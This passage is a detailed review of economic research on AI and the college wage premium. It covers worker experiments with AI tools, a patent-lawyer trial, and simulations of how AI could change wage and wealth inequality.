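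With supply held constant, growing demand raised the premium by 2.0 log points a year in the earlier period and by 0.5 in the later one. The elasticity of substitution between college and high school graduates also rose from about 2.5 to about 6, so employers could replace one with the other far more easily. If the supply of college graduates grows by 2 log points a year, the earlier figures imply that the premium rises by 1.2 log points a year, while the later ones imply a rise of 0.2, which is close to the observed stagnation.

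Job advertisements fit this account. Since 2010, the number asking for a college degree has fallen relative to the number asking for a high school diploma. The model is least reliable at the end of the period, where it implies that more graduates raise the premium, a result that Bengali and colleagues hesitate to emphasise. Their split between supply and demand in the 2020s is therefore uncertain, but the slowdown itself is well supported.

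The Cleveland Fed economists reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They find that graduates' productivity, relative to other workers', has not grown since about 2000. One explanation they consider is that newer machinery is simpler to operate. Another is that people without degrees now learn to use technology at school. In that case, technology may still favour skill, but a degree would be a weaker sign of it.

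They also project the premium to 2042 on the assumption that technology favours neither group. Graduates' share of labour rises from about 50 to 60 percent, and the premium falls from 89 to 76 percent. The projection doesn't include AI and implies a fall of about 0.36 log points a year, or 1.4 over four years. The existing trend could therefore explain about as much of the recent fall as Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín assign to AI. It can't explain most of the fall, because the premium has been falling more than three times as fast as projected.

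The rate at which graduates find work began to decline around 2000, Business Journal Daily reports. Barış Kaymak of the Cleveland Fed concludes that AI can't explain a 20-year trend but might have contributed to its acceleration.

### Technologies that need fewer graduates as they age

Hassan and colleagues offer a reason why demand for graduates would surge and then fade. They assume that graduates learn new technologies faster than others, and that this advantage shrinks as a technology becomes standardised and everyone learns to use it. The premium then depends on how many of the technologies in use are new.

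*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (NBER, 2026) traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. It found that 57 percent of the jobs associated with a technology require a degree when the technology first appears, and 34 percent do 80 years later. At those rates, if half of all technology jobs involved new technologies and half involved 80-year-old ones, about 46 percent would require a degree. If only a fifth involved new technologies and the rest 80-year-old ones, about 39 percent would.

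Inventors created 25 to 30 new technologies a year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. In the model, this wave raises the college premium by 32 percent between 1980 and 2010, after which the premium flattens and begins to fall. Even a permanently faster pace of invention would raise the premium only temporarily, because the ratio of old technologies to new ones would eventually return to its earlier level.

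A separate study of job titles by David Autor and three co-authors finds the same pattern in pay. Titles that first appeared between 2000 and 2018 pay 4.7 log points more than comparable older work, while titles from the 1970s pay slightly less.

The theory explains the plateau better than the fall since 2022. In an earlier version of *New Technologies and the College Premium*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025) predicted that without further changes in the pace of invention, the premium would return only halfway to its long-run level by 2080. The wave had added about 25 log points to the premium by 2010, so this implies a fall of roughly 12.5 log points over 70 years. At a steady rate, the premium would fall by 0.7 log points in four years, about a seventh of the actual fall. They also attribute only a quarter of the growth in demand for graduates since 1980 to the pace of invention, and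 the rest to other changes in production.

The theory suggests that AI would raise the premium at first. If AI is a burst of new technologies, graduates should learn to use them sooner and gain from it. This would not apply to a technology that is easy to learn from the start. Hassan and colleagues cite work by Francesco Caselli in which easy-to-learn technologies narrowed pay gaps in the 1910s, and chatbots that take instructions in ordinary language may be similar.

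### Wage gains at the bottom after the pandemic

The pandemic produced one of the tightest US labour markets in decades, with two vacancies at times for every unemployed person. Employers had to raise pay to compete for cooks, drivers and warehouse staff. Autor, Dube and McGrew found in 2023 that pay grew faster for less educated workers than for others during the pandemic and the early recovery. *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity*, a 2023 San Francisco Fed letter by Bengali and three co-authors, also attributes the premium's decline in this period to faster wage growth among high school graduates, with no slowdown in wage growth for college graduates. The decline was clearest among non-White workers.

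This explanation fits the part of the recent fall that came from non-graduates' rising pay, but it doesn't explain why graduates' real pay fell by 2 percent. Inflation might explain that, if firms adjusted salaries more slowly than hourly wages. Katz lists inflation, tight labour markets, remote work and AI as possible reasons why the premium has dropped so far below the model's prediction since the pandemic. Competition for staff also doesn't fully explain the timing, because it had eased by 2024, yet relative demand for graduates kept falling until 2026 in the accounting by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín.

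Minimum wages could have prolonged the wage gains of the lowest-paid workers. *The Race Between Education, Technology, and Institutions* (Vogel, 2022) adds minimum wages, unemployment and employers' power over wages to the supply-and-demand model. The extended model predicts the premium better in years that were not used to fit it, and it helps explain why premiums moved differently from state to state. The paper predates the recent fall, so it only suggests that some of what looks like weaker demand for graduates may be the effect of higher minimum wages on other workers' pay.

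### Britain and Australia

Britain's graduate premium has also fallen, for reasons other than generative AI. It declined over the past 25 years as the share of graduates in the workforce grew, according to a study co-authored by Anna Stansbury and reported in a Financial Times article that MIT News summarises. The article suggests that the supply of skilled workers has grown faster than the supply of skilled jobs. Forth's *British Growth and the Graduate Premium* calls the UK an outlier in this respect and mentions its high minimum wage and stagnant productivity.

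Fortune (2025) reports a larger fall in Britain, where graduates' pay advantage over minimum-wage workers has halved since 2007. This advantage can halve without any fall in graduates' pay if the minimum wage rises. For example, if a graduate earns 2.5 times the minimum wage, the advantage is 150 percent, and raising the minimum by 43 percent cuts it to 75 percent.

In Australia the degree wage premium has fallen by about one percentage point a year for 15 years, and by roughly twice that after accounting for working hours, according to Times Higher Education's *Degree wage premium in decline since 2010, finds study*. The researchers suggest that graduates' skills match employers' needs less well than before, and that many graduates start in jobs that don't need a degree.

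The US premium has fallen by more than two points a year since 2022, faster than Australia's on the simpler measure. Rich countries have similar office jobs and use the same chatbots. If AI caused much of the US fall, the British and Australian declines should therefore have sped up at about the same time. The published figures for those two countries are averages over 15 or 25 years, so they would not show such a change.

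## Experiments that give AI to workers of different skill

National wage figures mix the effect of AI with everything else that has changed since 2022. Researchers can isolate the effect of an AI tool by randomly assigning it to some workers and not others, so that the two groups differ only in their access to it and by chance. If researchers also know each worker's prior skill, they can measure whether AI narrows or widens the performance gap between stronger and weaker workers on the same task.

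Experiments that test which workers improve most with AI still need a group without it. Weak performers partly catch up by chance, so only the extra catching up among workers who had the tool is an effect of AI.

Trials measure output, such as the quality of a text or the number of customers helped per hour, but not what an employer would pay for that output.

### Early results: the weakest gained most

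In the best-known early trial, published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals with college degrees writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT raised the quality of the texts by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations. People finished about 40 percent faster, and their ratings were about 18 percent higher. Those who had written worse texts at the start gained more.

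*Generative AI at work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covers 5,172 customer-support agents doing their normal jobs at a large software company, and more than 3 million chats. An AI assistant analysed each chat and showed the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could copy, edit or ignore. The company gave agents access at different times, and the economists compared those who already had the assistant with those still waiting. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because managers may have started with teams that were about to improve anyway.

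Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30 to 34 percent, while the most experienced gained little. The economists suggest that the assistant had learned the practices of the best agents and passed them on, so the best agents had little to learn from it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, found a similar pattern among 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. With AI, consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by about 43 percent and those in the top half by 17 percent. If the first group had started at 4 out of 10 and the second at 6, AI would move them to about 5.7 and 7.0, shrinking the stronger group's lead from 50 to 23 percent. But AI made the consultants' work worse on some tasks that looked no harder than the rest.

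In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and less experienced developers again gained more. MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, reports that less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the assistant, so some of their larger gain may come from using it more.

### A trial across levels of education

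Most of these experiments compare workers within a single occupation, where hiring has already removed most differences in education. A smaller performance gap among consultants is therefore weak evidence about graduates' pay relative to everyone else's.

Cruces and colleagues ran a trial outside firms. In autumn 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school and at most half of a further qualification, and the more educated group had more education than that. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to identify the cause and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could chat with an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that had been given the report.

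The table gives average scores in standard deviations, relative to less educated people without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Gain from AI | 1.24 | 0.83 | −0.41 |

The −0.41 is an interaction term like those in the wage studies, but it measures output instead of pay. AI closed about three quarters of the output gap between more and less educated participants. Judging from the chat logs, the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant better, which may explain why a small gap remained.

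Cruces and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-5-mini, to mark the answers, and a model might give higher marks to prose that resembles its own. To check this, they had two economics students mark a tenth of the answers by hand, and the marks agreed closely. About 13 percent of the group without the assistant seem to have used AI anyway, so the true gains may be somewhat larger. A bigger limitation is that the task took about 20 minutes and required no specialist knowledge, which is much of what employers pay graduates for.

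In a Harvard study, 78 employees at the trading firm IG Group wrote articles on investment. *AI Cut Writing Time 75% but Couldn't Close the Expertise Gap*, AI Productivity's summary of the study, reports that AI cut writing time by 75 percent and planning time by 66 percent across marketing staff, technology specialists and the web analysts who write such articles every day. People who knew the subject still produced better work.

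### Cases in which the stronger gained more

Some studies find that AI helps stronger performers more, the opposite of the early pattern. Nicholas Otis and co-authors gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. Cruces and colleagues report that it had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, because entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Another researcher found that more able participants in a university debating competition gained more from AI.

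The results probably differ because some tasks require more from the person using the AI. A support agent sees a ready answer to a question the customer has already asked. An entrepreneur has to decide which problem to raise, judge whether the advice suits the business and spend money acting on it. Profit also depends on every decision over several months, while a rating in a writing trial depends on one document.

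AI agents, which carry out a whole job on instruction, may resemble the entrepreneur's case more than the support desk. *Who the Agent Rewards*, an online explainer, contrasts the early trials with Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 sessions with a coding agent, in which expertise still helped. That analysis wasn't a trial, and experts may give the agent different jobs than beginners do.

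Few randomised trials have tested AI agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report one in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, run in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. An agent answered standard questions while workers in the test group supervised it and took over when it failed. Chats became shorter, but customers gave lower ratings to the kind of chats the agent could handle. Workers successfully resolved most of the chats in which the agent had a technical problem. They did worse once a customer was angry, partly because they put in less effort. Workers who stepped in early reduced the harm, so the job now partly requires knowing when to take over.

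An earlier kind of assistant at Alibaba helped workers without replacing them in the chat. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that weaker agents improved most in speed and customer ratings, while top performers replied more slowly and more of their customers contacted support again soon afterward. The gap between them therefore narrowed partly because the best agents' service got worse.

### Patent lawyers with and without the AI

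These trials mostly test people while they are using AI. David Autor and six Google researchers also tested people without it in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026). According to Park's Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms, 90 to a drafting assistant that Google was developing and 43 to their usual tools. The assistant could rewrite passages, insert text, criticise a draft and find inconsistencies. Its main chat model became Gemini 2.5 Pro during the trial, so it was newer than the systems in the early trials.

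The lawyers drafted a patent for an imaginary invention after about 10 days and another after about 90. They then all corrected a faulty draft without AI. Typical faults were words such as "must" or "essential", which can narrow the protection a patent gives. Two attorneys from another firm marked each piece without knowing who had used AI. Seniors were lawyers with at least seven years of experience.

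| Test | AI allowed | Lead of the AI group, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Draft after 10 days | AI group only | 0.34 |
| Draft after 90 days | AI group only | 0.38 |
| Correction after 90 days | nobody | 0.32 overall, 0.45 among seniors, none on average among juniors |

Juniors gained more than seniors while they had the assistant, as in the earlier trials. Without it, only the seniors were ahead. The Signal's newsletter on AI and work, *Human Advancement* (2026), also highlights this result. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, which Autor wrote with one of the Google researchers, reports that more of the juniors' scores were strong and more were weak. Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

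The sample is too small to give that conclusion much support. Only 91 lawyers took the last test, and 24 of them were juniors, 7 without AI and 17 with it. If scores vary about as much in each group as among the lawyers without AI, the standard error of the effect on juniors is roughly √(1/7 + 1/17), or 0.45 standard deviations. The true effect on juniors could then be anything from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 0.9, a range that includes the seniors' 0.45. The difference between the effects on seniors and juniors has a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be chance. The researchers had registered the trial for up to 350 participants (Autor 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*).

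The unaided test may not be a pure test of skill either. Lawyers had four hours in total for the second draft and the correction. If the assistant helped them finish the draft sooner, they had more time and energy left for the correction. Lichtenberg adds that Google paid for the study and that all the firms draft patents for Google.

Other trials disagree about what people retain after using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran trials with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. After about ten minutes with AI, people who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Cruces and colleagues found no such harm. On unaided questions right after the main task, their less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated participants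 who hadn't, but 0.20 lower than more educated participants who had. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes students who used AI early in a legal exercise and later did better without it.

How people use AI may explain some of the disagreement. In a trial with 52 software developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among developers who asked it for explanations. Cruces and colleagues found that heavy use of AI was associated with good unaided answers only among people who also worked hard on the task themselves.

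The patent trial matters for the skill premium mostly because of what it would imply over a decade. If juniors produce better drafts but learn less from them, firms will later have fewer capable seniors, and workers with scarcer skills usually earn more.

### From output to pay

In most of these trials, beginners gained the most, but since ChatGPT's release, starting pay in American office jobs exposed to AI has fallen most for junior posts. Both can be true because a trial holds fixed most of what determines pay. The price of writing doesn't change when a few hundred writers get faster, but it probably falls when every writer does.

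Suppose a town has 100 graduates and 100 other workers who do paperwork for clients. Everyone can draft documents, but only graduates may advise clients. A graduate drafts 3 documents an hour and a non-graduate 2. At 10 dollars a document, they earn 30 and 20 dollars an hour. Twenty graduates draft and 80 give advice, which also pays 30 dollars an hour. Then AI becomes available, and a trial finds that everyone now drafts 6 documents an hour, which closes the output gap.

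The effect on pay depends on the clients. Assume that they spend a total of 6,000 dollars an hour instead of 5,000 because the service is better value.

| | Before AI | After AI, clients want more advice | After AI, clients divide spending as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on documents, dollars an hour | 2,600 | 2,100 | 3,120 |
| Spending on advice, dollars an hour | 2,400 | 3,900 | 2,880 |
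| Non-graduate's hourly pay | 20 | 21 | 30 |
| Graduate's hourly pay | 30 | 39 | 30 |
| Graduate premium, percent | 50 | 86 | 0 |

In the middle column, cheaper documents increase the demand for advice. All the graduates move into advising and share 3,900 dollars, while the non-graduates share 2,100. Documents cost only 3.50 dollars each, so the non-graduates' pay barely rises even though they produce three times as many. In the last column, clients still spend 52 percent of their money on documents. Four graduates stay in drafting, where they are no faster than anyone else, and everyone earns 30 dollars. The same trial result is therefore compatible with a graduate wage premium of either 86 percent or zero.

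The example also depends on the rule that only graduates may advise. If AI let non-graduates do that work as well, everyone would earn 30 dollars in the middle column too. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that when automation removes an occupation's expert tasks, its pay falls but more people can do it, so pay and employment can move in opposite directions.

Who keeps the gain depends on contracts and bargaining. A support worker who earns 2 dollars a chat and handles 10 chats an hour makes 20 dollars an hour. If AI raises the number of chats by 34 percent, hourly earnings rise to 26.80 dollars. If the company then cuts the rate to 1.50 dollars, the worker again earns about 20 dollars an hour, and the company or its customers get the benefit. A worker on a fixed hourly wage gains nothing unless the employer decides to share. In the Alibaba trial of the AI agent, the company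 paid workers per chat, and paid for chats in the AI agent's category whether the AI or the worker handled them. That favoured the workers, but it was the payment rule for a 17-day experiment. The Danish workers who saved time with chatbots saw no detectable change in pay.

Trials also test only one or two tasks from jobs that contain dozens. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model how automating one task affects pay. The remaining tasks take up more of the job, so a worker's pay depends on how well he or she does them. Someone who drafts badly but handles clients well gains from automated drafting, and a colleague with the opposite strengths loses. A trial that ranks people by their drafting would not show who gains and who loses in this way. Freund and Mann project that moderate exposure to AI helps workers on average and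 high exposure harms them, with large differences between people in the same occupation.

Firms may also reorganise work once they have used a tool for a few years. In the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) writes that economists know almost nothing about this so far, because research has looked at individual workers and tasks. Most trials use AI assistants, which leave a person in charge, and Ide and Talamàs's model predicts very different effects on pay when AI works alone.

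Evidence from Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for short jobs, hints that clients are responding to narrower gaps in output between workers. According to UX Tigers, a website on design, an analysis of 2.26 million Upwork contracts by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang found that credentials and reputation carry less weight in hiring than they did before ChatGPT. The finding concerns hiring, not rates of pay. Upwork is also close to the ideal place for such a change, because clients buy a single piece of work and can judge it directly. Most employees' pay is tied less directly to their output, because it also depends on salary scales, promotion systems and sometimes licences.

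## What the link implies for wage inequality

A smaller skill premium doesn't necessarily mean less inequality. AI could narrow the average wage gap between graduates and workers without degrees while widening other gaps. These include the gaps between graduates in different jobs, such as surgeons and social workers, between younger and older workers in the same office, and between people who own shares and those who live on wages alone.

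### How much the college premium contributes

A common measure of wage inequality is the variance of log wages, the average squared distance between a worker's log wage and the mean. It splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. With two groups, the part between them is

between-group variance = p × (1 − p) × g²

where p is the share of graduates and g is the college wage premium in logs. Suppose 40 percent of workers are graduates. At the 2022 premium of 0.626 the between-group variance is 0.24 × 0.626², or about 0.094. At the 2026 premium of 0.575 it is about 0.079. That is a 16 percent drop, twice the percentage fall in the premium itself, because the formula squares the premium.

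The total variance of log wages has to come from a separate source. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) uses a US survey for its simulation. In that survey, workers at the 90th percentile earn 4.01 times as much per hour as workers at the 10th. If log wages follow a bell curve, those two percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is ln(4.01)/2.56, or 0.54, and the variance is about 0.29.

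On these figures, the gap between graduates and everyone else makes up about a third of wage inequality, and the fall in the premium since 2022 reduced total wage inequality by about 5 percent. The next table converts this into the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th, keeping inequality within each group fixed.

| College wage premium, in logs | 90–10 pay ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.626, as in 2022 | 4.01 |
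| 0.611, if only the part that goes with AI exposure had happened | 3.97 |
| 0.575, as in 2026 | 3.87 |
| 0, if a degree brought no extra pay | 3.14 |

The second row uses Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín's estimate that exposure accounts for roughly 28 percent of the fall. Even if that estimate is right, AI's effect through the college premium has barely changed overall wage inequality.

This calculation mixes sources, since the survey follows one generation of steadily employed people while the premium covers the whole workforce. As a partial check, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Effect of additional covariates on the between-group variance* puts the variance between groups defined by age and education at 0.087 for 2015 to 2019. Adding age should increase the between-group variance, so the figure of 0.094 for education alone may be somewhat high, and the true effect of the falling premium somewhat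 smaller.

Rising returns to education explain three quarters of the growth in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but Katz calculates that they explain only 33 percent of the growth from 2000 to 2023. More recently, inequality has fallen, mostly for reasons unconnected with AI. *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures* (Roh and Wilmers, 2026) reports that the decline from 2014 to 2024 undid about 40 percent of the rise since 1982. Using a government survey of about 400,000 workplaces a year, Roh and Wilmers find that the decline came almost entirely from rising pay in low-wage occupations, which other researchers have linked to tight labour markets and higher minimum wages. But pay among people doing the same job at the same workplace was more unequal in 2022 than in 2014. They also note that the decline began before language models could have had any meaningful effect.

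AI can also widen wage gaps within a skill group. Suppose a quarter of graduates in exposed jobs are juniors who earn 50 log points less than their senior colleagues. If that gap grows by 6 log points, about as much as the gap between senior and junior starting pay grew in exposed American office jobs, the variance of log wages within the group rises by 0.1875 × (0.56² − 0.50²), or 0.012. If the group makes up a quarter of the workforce, this adds 0.003 to the national variance and offsets about a fifth of the reduction from the smaller college premium.

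### A simulation in which AI narrows pay gaps

Decompositions describe past changes. To estimate what AI might do once it has spread, Althoff and Reichardt built a model of the American labour market in which people can learn and change occupation. Each worker has five skills (manual, maths, social, technical and verbal) on a scale from 1 to 7, and each task requires a certain level of each. They estimated the model from the careers of people in the survey, then had language models rate how AI would change 19,530 tasks. The ratings cover slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, as defined in a forecasting study. In the moderate case, AI can handle almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days.

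AI can affect a task in three ways:

- **Automation** means that AI does the task without a worker. In the moderate case this applies to 22 percent of tasks.
- **Augmentation** means that everyone does the task faster by the same percentage.
- **Simplification** means that the task requires less skill. The most common change in the moderate case is a drop of one point on the scale.

Only simplification directly favours the less skilled. In the model, a worker who is d points short of a required skill produces exp(−0.044 × d²) times as much as someone who meets the requirement.

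| Output on the task | Verbal skill 3 | Verbal skill 5 | Lead of the more skilled worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.84 | 1.00 | 19 percent |
| AI makes everyone 25 percent faster | 1.05 | 1.25 | 19 percent |
| AI lowers the required skill to 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 percent |

The table leaves out skilled workers' general advantage on every task, which none of the three changes affects. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, so lowering the requirement helps the people furthest below it the most.

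In the moderate case, average wages rise by 28 percent and the 90–10 ratio falls by 24 percent. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. Pay at the 99th percentile barely changes. When Althoff and Reichardt switch simplification off and keep the other two effects, inequality rises slightly.

Simplification narrows pay gaps within occupations, as in the table, and between them. When a well-paid occupation requires less skill, more people can enter it, and the competition holds down its pay. For example, wages stay flat for management analysts and similar specialists, while the average worker gains 28 percent.

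Most of the growth in average wages comes from augmentation, which on its own adds 22 percent, while automation adds 8 percent. Simplification on its own lowers average wages by 3 percent, because people in the model learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability and learn less when tasks get easier. Average verbal skill drops from 3.58 to 3.34, the largest fall among the five skills.

Verbal skill loses the most value, while manual and maths skills hold theirs best. Althoff and Reichardt used the skill content of college majors to estimate which degrees would gain. Mechanics, engineering and architecture rise relative to the average major, and law, philosophy and political science fall, but only a few percentage points separate the top and bottom of the list. Early evidence doesn't fit this ranking well. In the Census Bureau study of new graduates, engineering is among the fields most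 exposed to AI, and earnings fell sharply in the most exposed tenth of fields.

How much to trust the predicted fall in inequality depends on whether AI simplifies work to this extent. Early trials, in which weaker performers gained most, support this for single tasks. Job advertisements also provide some support. In occupations where the model predicts more simplification, the use of specialist vocabulary followed the same trend as elsewhere until 2022 and then dropped. By early 2026 the drop was 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. But employers cutting technical hiring for other reasons would also have changed what they wrote. The size of the simplification effect comes from a language model's guesses about how much skill each task will need. Two economists who rated tasks in their own occupation agreed with the language models about as well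 as they agreed with each other, but this checks only one occupation out of hundreds.

Althoff and Reichardt also drop the assumption that everyone adopts AI. Using survey data on who uses it at work, they estimate adoption costs equal to 28 percent of output for workers with the least ability to learn and 22 percent for those with the most. The 90–10 ratio then still falls by 15 percent in the moderate case, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. Pay must therefore fall for many people in the upper part of the distribution, and inequality narrows largely because of these losses rather than a general rise in which the low-paid gain most.

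The model also has no unemployment, so everyone who loses a job finds another. Pay equals what a worker adds to output, so employers' bargaining power has no effect. These two assumptions exclude much of what could make AI bad for low earners.

### Robots that use AI

Generative AI does not affect most manual work, which protects many low-paid jobs in the simulation. An earlier version of *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, November 2025) also simulates AI that can handle physical objects, as robots and self-driving vehicles do. In that version, average wages rose by 39 percent, compared with 24 percent for generative AI alone. Inequality followed a similar pattern in both cases because simplification still drove it.

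Which occupations gained and which lost changed much more. Food preparation, farming, production and transport all gained from generative AI alone but lost once AI could also do physical work. Office, transport and production jobs each lost more than a quarter of their total wages, while total wages in education and in community and social services more than doubled. Gains from generative AI alone had little connection with an occupation's usual level of education, but with robots they went mostly to occupations with more educated workers.

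Inequality hardly changes even though the gains move towards educated occupations, probably because total wages combine pay with the number of workers. An occupation can double its total wages by adding many workers. In this model, AI makes teaching and care work easier, so people who leave driving and factory work can move into those jobs. If retraining is harder than the model assumes, robots would hurt low-paid workers far more than these results suggest. The June 2026 version does not include this scenario.

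### Lower entry barriers against higher productivity

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) start from a similar idea but reach the opposite conclusion in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. They define expertise as the knowledge, training or credentials needed to do a job professionally. AI can lower the expertise a job requires by making its tasks easier or by taking over its hardest ones. More people then qualify, and the job loses some of the extra pay that came from a scarcity of qualified workers. For example, nurse practitioners using AI might do parts of a diagnosis that used to require a physician.

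Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks, with and without AI, and calculated how many more workers would qualify for each of 923 occupations. Exposure scores predict this increase poorly. University teaching assistants and aerospace engineers have similar shares of exposed tasks, but the pool of qualified workers grows by nearly 30 percentage points for teaching assistants and hardly at all for engineers. AI can grade papers and prepare course material, which are among the more expert parts of a teaching assistant's job. For engineers, it mostly takes over documentation and record keeping, so the remaining work is harder on average. Few workers are close to an engineer's level of expertise, so a slightly lower requirement lets in few newcomers.

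They weigh this against the time AI saves, which is greater in more expert occupations. The table gives the results for pay differences between American occupations.

| Case | Variance of log wages between occupations | 90–10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | 3.17 |
| Lower entry barriers only | 0.187 | 2.90 |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 | 3.88 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.46 |

Lower barriers reduce the variance by 7 percent, but higher productivity raises it by 26 percent. With both effects, it rises by 14 percent.

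Much of the disagreement with Althoff and Reichardt probably comes from one number, the elasticity of substitution, here between occupations. Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57 and Hosseini and Lichtinger use 5. In the standard version of such models, an occupation's relative pay is proportional to

(productivity)^(1 − 1/σ) × (number of workers)^(−1/σ)

where σ is this elasticity. The next table applies the formula to a well-paid occupation.

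| Change in the occupation | Relative pay if σ is 1.57 | Relative pay if σ is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers become 10 percent more productive | +3.5 percent | +7.9 percent |
| 10 percent more people work in it | −5.9 percent | −1.9 percent |

If σ is low, clients don't buy much more legal work when lawyers get faster, so the price of legal work falls and lawyers keep little of the gain. New entrants also lower pay sharply. If σ is high, workers keep most of the productivity gain and new entrants lower pay only a little. Both differences push Hosseini and Lichtinger's result towards more inequality. Althoff and Reichardt tested a more detailed demand structure and found similar effects on inequality, but that structure also makes it hard to replace one occupation with another in the same industry, with an elasticity of 0.90. As with the condition for a falling premium in Bloom and colleagues'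 model, the sign of the result depends on elasticities that nobody has measured for an economy with widespread AI.

The two studies also measure different things. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, everyone in an occupation earns the same, so it leaves out any narrowing of the gap between stronger and weaker workers in the same job. The trials found AI's clearest effect on that gap. The 14 percent rise is therefore an upper-end estimate for wage inequality as a whole.

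Lower barriers also take time to reduce inequality. In a second model, Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate the time needed to retrain from each occupation to every other, and find that AI shortens the average from 1.15 years to 0.89. In the model, this change alone reduces pay inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, and about 80 percent of the reduction occurs within nine years. The model leaves out productivity gains, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

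### The very top, first jobs and bargaining power

Hosseini and Lichtinger find that pay rises sharply in the most expert occupations, because AI makes workers there more productive and few others can qualify for the jobs. The college premium averages over all graduates, so it can fall while the pay gap between a small group at the top and everyone else widens, as can happen in Ide and Talamàs's model. Althoff and Reichardt's model is a poor guide to this group because its top 1 percent earn 2 percent of all wages before AI, compared with 5 percent in the survey data.

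Young people who fail to find a first job are missing from wage statistics. Suppose 100 young workers are split evenly between jobs that pay 20 and 30 dollars an hour, and 10 of the lower-paid workers lose their jobs. The variance of log wages among those still working falls slightly, from 0.0411 to 0.0406, even though 10 people now earn nothing. Measured wage inequality could therefore fall while hiring of beginners collapses, and employment losses among young Americans in exposed occupations make this a practical concern. People who miss out on these jobs also lose the practice that would have raised their later pay.

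Weaker bargaining power can also lower workers' wages without changing measured wage inequality. If employers pay everyone 7 percent less, the variance of log wages doesn't change, since each worker's log wage falls by the same amount. The estimates by Azar and colleagues imply losses of roughly this kind at every level of exposure. The money goes to the firms' owners, and measures of wage inequality don't include them.

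### Wages against wealth

In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) study asset ownership as well as wages, using a British survey of 28,588 workers. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile have jobs in which AI can do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. People in the top tenth also have the most wealth, keep more of it in risky assets with high returns, and depend least on wages. High earners' pay is therefore most at risk from AI, but they are also the best placed to profit from it as investors.

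One extension of the task model adds the return on capital to the displacement and productivity effects. When AI lets capital do more tasks, that return rises because the supply of capital can't grow quickly enough to meet demand. In an invented example, one person has a million dollars in assets, another has 10,000 dollars, and the yearly return rises from 4 to 5.5 percent. The first person's yearly income from capital rises by 15,000 dollars and the second's by 150 dollars, so the income gap between them can widen even if the pay gap narrows.

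| Dollars a year | High earner | Low earner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage before AI | 100,000 | 25,000 | 4.0 |
| Wage after AI | 95,000 | 25,750 | 3.7 |
| Wage and capital income before AI | 140,000 | 25,400 | 5.5 |
| Wage and capital income after AI | 150,000 | 26,300 | 5.7 |

The high earner takes a 5 percent pay cut and still ends up further ahead.

Rockall and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 100 when one person has everything. They ran the model once for AI and once for the automation of routine work by robots and ordinary software. In both runs, the exposed occupations account for 30 percent of all working hours, so the runs differ mainly in whose jobs are exposed.

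| Technology | Change in wage Gini, points | Change in wealth Gini, points |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine work | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |

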